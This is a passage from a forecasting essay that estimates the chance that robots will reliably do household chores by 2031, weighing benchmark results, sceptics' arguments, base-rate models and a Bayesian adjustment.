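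Chen and colleagues ran the most useful independent test. They gave ten programs 18 tasks on real robot arms, with ten trials per task. The best, a 2025 program called π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of trials. It never completed seven of the tasks, and almost half its successes came from stacking bowls and standing up bottles. Skilled people who controlled the same kinds of arms remotely succeeded every time, so the failures came from the software rather than the arms.

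Even that test was easier than the event in one respect, because the programs had trained on data from the same robots and tasks. In a simulated version, Chen and colleagues changed the objects, lighting, background and clutter. The program that scored highest in ordinary scenes fell from 22 points out of 100 to less than 2, and none of the ten best kept more than a third of its score. The drop was smaller in *X2Real* (2026), another simulated benchmark, where the developers' own program succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

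Figure reports much better results from real homes. In September 2026 it said that robots running its Helix 2.5 software had completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the robot had to finish the whole task, such as putting all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, and that a trial failed if a person stepped in for safety. Figure set the scoring rules before the trials began.

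These figures come from the company, and nobody outside it has reviewed them, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Figure also chose the three chores and trained the robot to do them in other places. The 56% and the 12.8% aren't two points in a trend, because they come from different robots, different tasks and different amounts of training for each task.

### Can robots learn from people and from the web?

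Optimists think robots are starting to benefit from the methods that transformed language models. Figure trained two versions of its software on the same examples of the three chores, but one had first learned from Index, the company's huge collection of recordings of people doing everyday things. That version completed 56% of trials, and the other completed 9%. According to 华尔街见闻, Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or some 50,000 hours a day, so the old complaint that robots lack data may become less important.

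Other kinds of data also seem to help. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model by removing one source of training data at a time. In unfamiliar cases, the full version followed instructions 94% of the time. The rate fell to 80% without pictures and text from the web, and to 33% without data from robots in many other places. In familiar cases, removing the web data made no difference. This is what one would expect if knowledge from the web helps robots deal with new things, though a robot can follow an instruction without finishing the job.

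General AI models may supply some of the missing skill. When engineers connected GPT-6 Astra to a robot arm, it taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble copies of itself within two years. He assumes that once robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI can plan how to combine them, but robots still lack that reliable dexterity.

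Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. Video shows how hands move, but it leaves out the forces and textures that people feel. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch. In one experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips. He argues that speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers already knew how to capture and store sound and pictures, and that nobody has an equivalent for touch. In 2025 he concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. The same year, according to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists that the problem was a few years from being solved.

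Figure's results only partly answer Brooks. They show that recordings of people can help a robot cope with new homes, but the three chores need little sense of touch. Benjie Holson, a roboticist whom Brooks quotes, had already explained that a robot can fold towels with a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimetres. Figure required the towels' corners to meet within an inch, or 2.5 centimetres. A fairer test of Brooks's argument would include buttoning a shirt or finding keys in a bag. Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that touch sensors and cameras in the palm let an earlier version pick out single pills, but a demonstration doesn't show how often it failed.

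Chen and colleagues' test is evidence against part of Brooks's case. Its remote operators completed every trial, including putting a cap on a pen and inserting a charger, even though Brooks himself says that people who control robots this way feel very little of what the robot touches. A robot with good enough judgment must therefore be able to do many useful tasks without a human sense of touch.

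Brooks predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that robot hands in practical use will remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. Even if he is right, a robot on wheels with two simple grippers might pass the chore test. Brooks runs a company that builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this dispute, as Figure does.

### Reliability and cost

The sceptics' other main argument is about reliability. In September 2025, Holson published a list of 15 chores, including opening doors and peeling an orange. Within about three and a half months, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them, which Holson called "wild". But the robot succeeded only 52% of the time, and on almost all of the chores it took four to ten times as long as a person. The company used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach it to turn a sock inside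 out.

Holson issued a harder list of tasks in January 2026, and by late August nobody seemed to have announced a solution to any of them. Figure's robots have since made beds, one of the tasks on the list, but under Figure's own rules rather than Holson's.

Long chores require each step to be very reliable. Suppose a robot tidies 14 toys, has the same chance of success with each, and clears the whole room in 56% of trials. Its success rate per toy is then

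0.56^(1/14) ≈ 96%

To clear the room 90% of the time, the robot would need a 99.3% success rate at each step, which means making about a fifth as many mistakes as it does now. That might take one year of good progress, or many years if the remaining mistakes all have different causes.

Falling prices help mainly by letting more laboratories buy robots. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, though part of that drop may come from customers buying smaller models. But Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey estimates the robot itself accounts for only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying it. Most of the rest pays for safety systems. At that ratio, a 72% cut in the robot's price would reduce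 the total by about 14%. Lighter humanoids might need less protective equipment, which would save more.

### What the failure record implies

Counting from 1961, the field has gone 65 years without success. The t ÷ (T + t) rule gives a 7% chance (5 ÷ 70) of success in the next five years. Davidson's formula, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, gives 1.4%. Neither estimate accounts for the surge in effort.

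To count effort instead, the forecaster needs to know how fast the field's cumulative effort is growing, and no reliable count exists. She can try two guesses. In one, effort grows by 11% a year, as Davidson estimated for AI research as a whole, and the cumulative total becomes 1.7 times as large by the end of 2031. In the other, the total doubles every two years and becomes 5.7 times as large. Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model then gives these chances of success:

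| Most effort the problem could take | Effort grows 1.7-fold | Effort grows 5.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the effort so far | 11% | 38% |
| 1,000 times | 8% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 times | 4% | 13% |

### Is there a trend to extend?

The nearest thing to a trend is two results from Chen and colleagues' test on real arms. π0, from 2024, succeeded in 3 of 180 trials, and its successor π0.5 succeeded in 23. Success rates can't rise in a straight line for ever, so it is better to compare odds. These improved from 3:177 to 23:157, or about 8.6-fold. A 90% success rate means odds of 9:1, which requires a further 61-fold improvement. The number of steps of the same size still needed is

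log 61 ÷ log 8.6 ≈ 1.9

The projected date for the best program to reach 90% depends on the period used to estimate the pace. If each step takes a year, as the one from 2024 to 2025 did, the date is 2027. However, π0.5 still had the highest score in July 2026, and the best 2026 program in the test reached only 7.2%. If the whole period from 2024 to 2026 counts as one step, the date is 2030. A projection based only on the time since π0.5 appeared never reaches 90%, because the top score has not risen.

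This is even less certain because π0 succeeded only three times, all at stacking bowls. Its true success rate could have been anything from about 0.3% to 5%, so the remaining distance could be between one and four steps. The test also left out Figure's software. Two data points from one family of programs are too few to establish a trend, and averaging 2027, 2030 and never would produce a date that only looks precise.

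In laser fusion, a measured yield close to the goal justified setting aside the record of failures. The robot data don't justify that, so she has to start her estimate with a guess about effort and adjust it modestly based on performance.

### A small adjustment for attention

In August 2026 a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where the fastest time the year before was more than 20 seconds. Such feats attract attention, but they are nearly useless as a measure of how well robots can do housework. Running and dancing take place on a floor that stays still, but housework involves handling objects such as pillows, which change shape when picked up. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, including himself, are "not very good at judging progress in robotics".

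Some demonstrations are misleading. The Tesla robots that served drinks at an event in October 2024 apparently had human operators. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 essay, that hype can spread much faster than research advances, and that people confuse the two. Attention may also have attracted money and researchers, but the estimate of effort already includes those. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 for the coverage seems generous enough.

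### Putting the estimate together

Suppose the forecaster starts from 25%, the figure for fast-growing effort and a problem that could take up to a thousand times the effort so far. The odds are 1:3. She then judges that a result like Figure's is 1.5 times as likely if the event is coming by 2031 as if it isn't. She would use a higher ratio if outsiders had run the trials or the chores had needed more touch. With the adjustment for attention, the odds become

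(1 × 1.5 × 1.1):3 = 1.65:3

which is a probability of about 35%. Applying the same adjustments to the lowest and highest figures in the table gives a range from 6% to 50%. Someone who counted only the failed years, and made no adjustments, would say 1% to 7%.

This estimate depends most on how fast effort is growing. Switching from the slow guess to the fast one multiplies every starting figure by 3.3, a slightly larger effect than lowering the largest plausible effort from a million times to a hundred times. A yearly count of the people and money in robot learning would therefore improve the forecast more than another expert's opinion about dexterity.

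Several things that could happen by late 2028 should change the estimate:

| Observation | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Outsiders repeat Figure's test in new homes and get 56% or better | Raises it a lot |
| The best program in Chen and colleagues' real-arm test reaches about 56% by mid-2028, as the slower trend implies | Raises it |
| The best score there is still below 25% | Lowers it |
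| Robots complete chores on Holson's second list that depend on force, such as hammering a nail | Raises it, and weakens Brooks's case |
| A robot learns a new chore from a few examples instead of hours of data | Raises it |
| Index grows tenfold and success in unfamiliar homes hardly changes | Lowers it a lot |
| Companies publish how often home robots need remote help, and the rate falls steadily | Raises it |
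| Investment falls, or laboratories stop hiring | Lowers it |

A successful repeat of Figure's test would raise the 35% estimate to about 62% if that result were three times as likely when the event is near as when it is not. A stagnant score in the independent test might be half as likely when the event is near, which would lower the estimate to about 22%. By 2028, both figures would need to be lowered further because only three years would be left.

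Product launches deserve less weight than any of these. The Chinese company GigaAI plans to sell a home robot for about $15,000 in June 2027, according to Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*. In company demonstrations, the robot chops vegetables, fries eggs and makes a bed. Launching on time would show that GigaAI can manufacture and sell the robot. To judge whether it can do the chores, forecasters would need reports from its first customers on how often they had to finish the job themselves.
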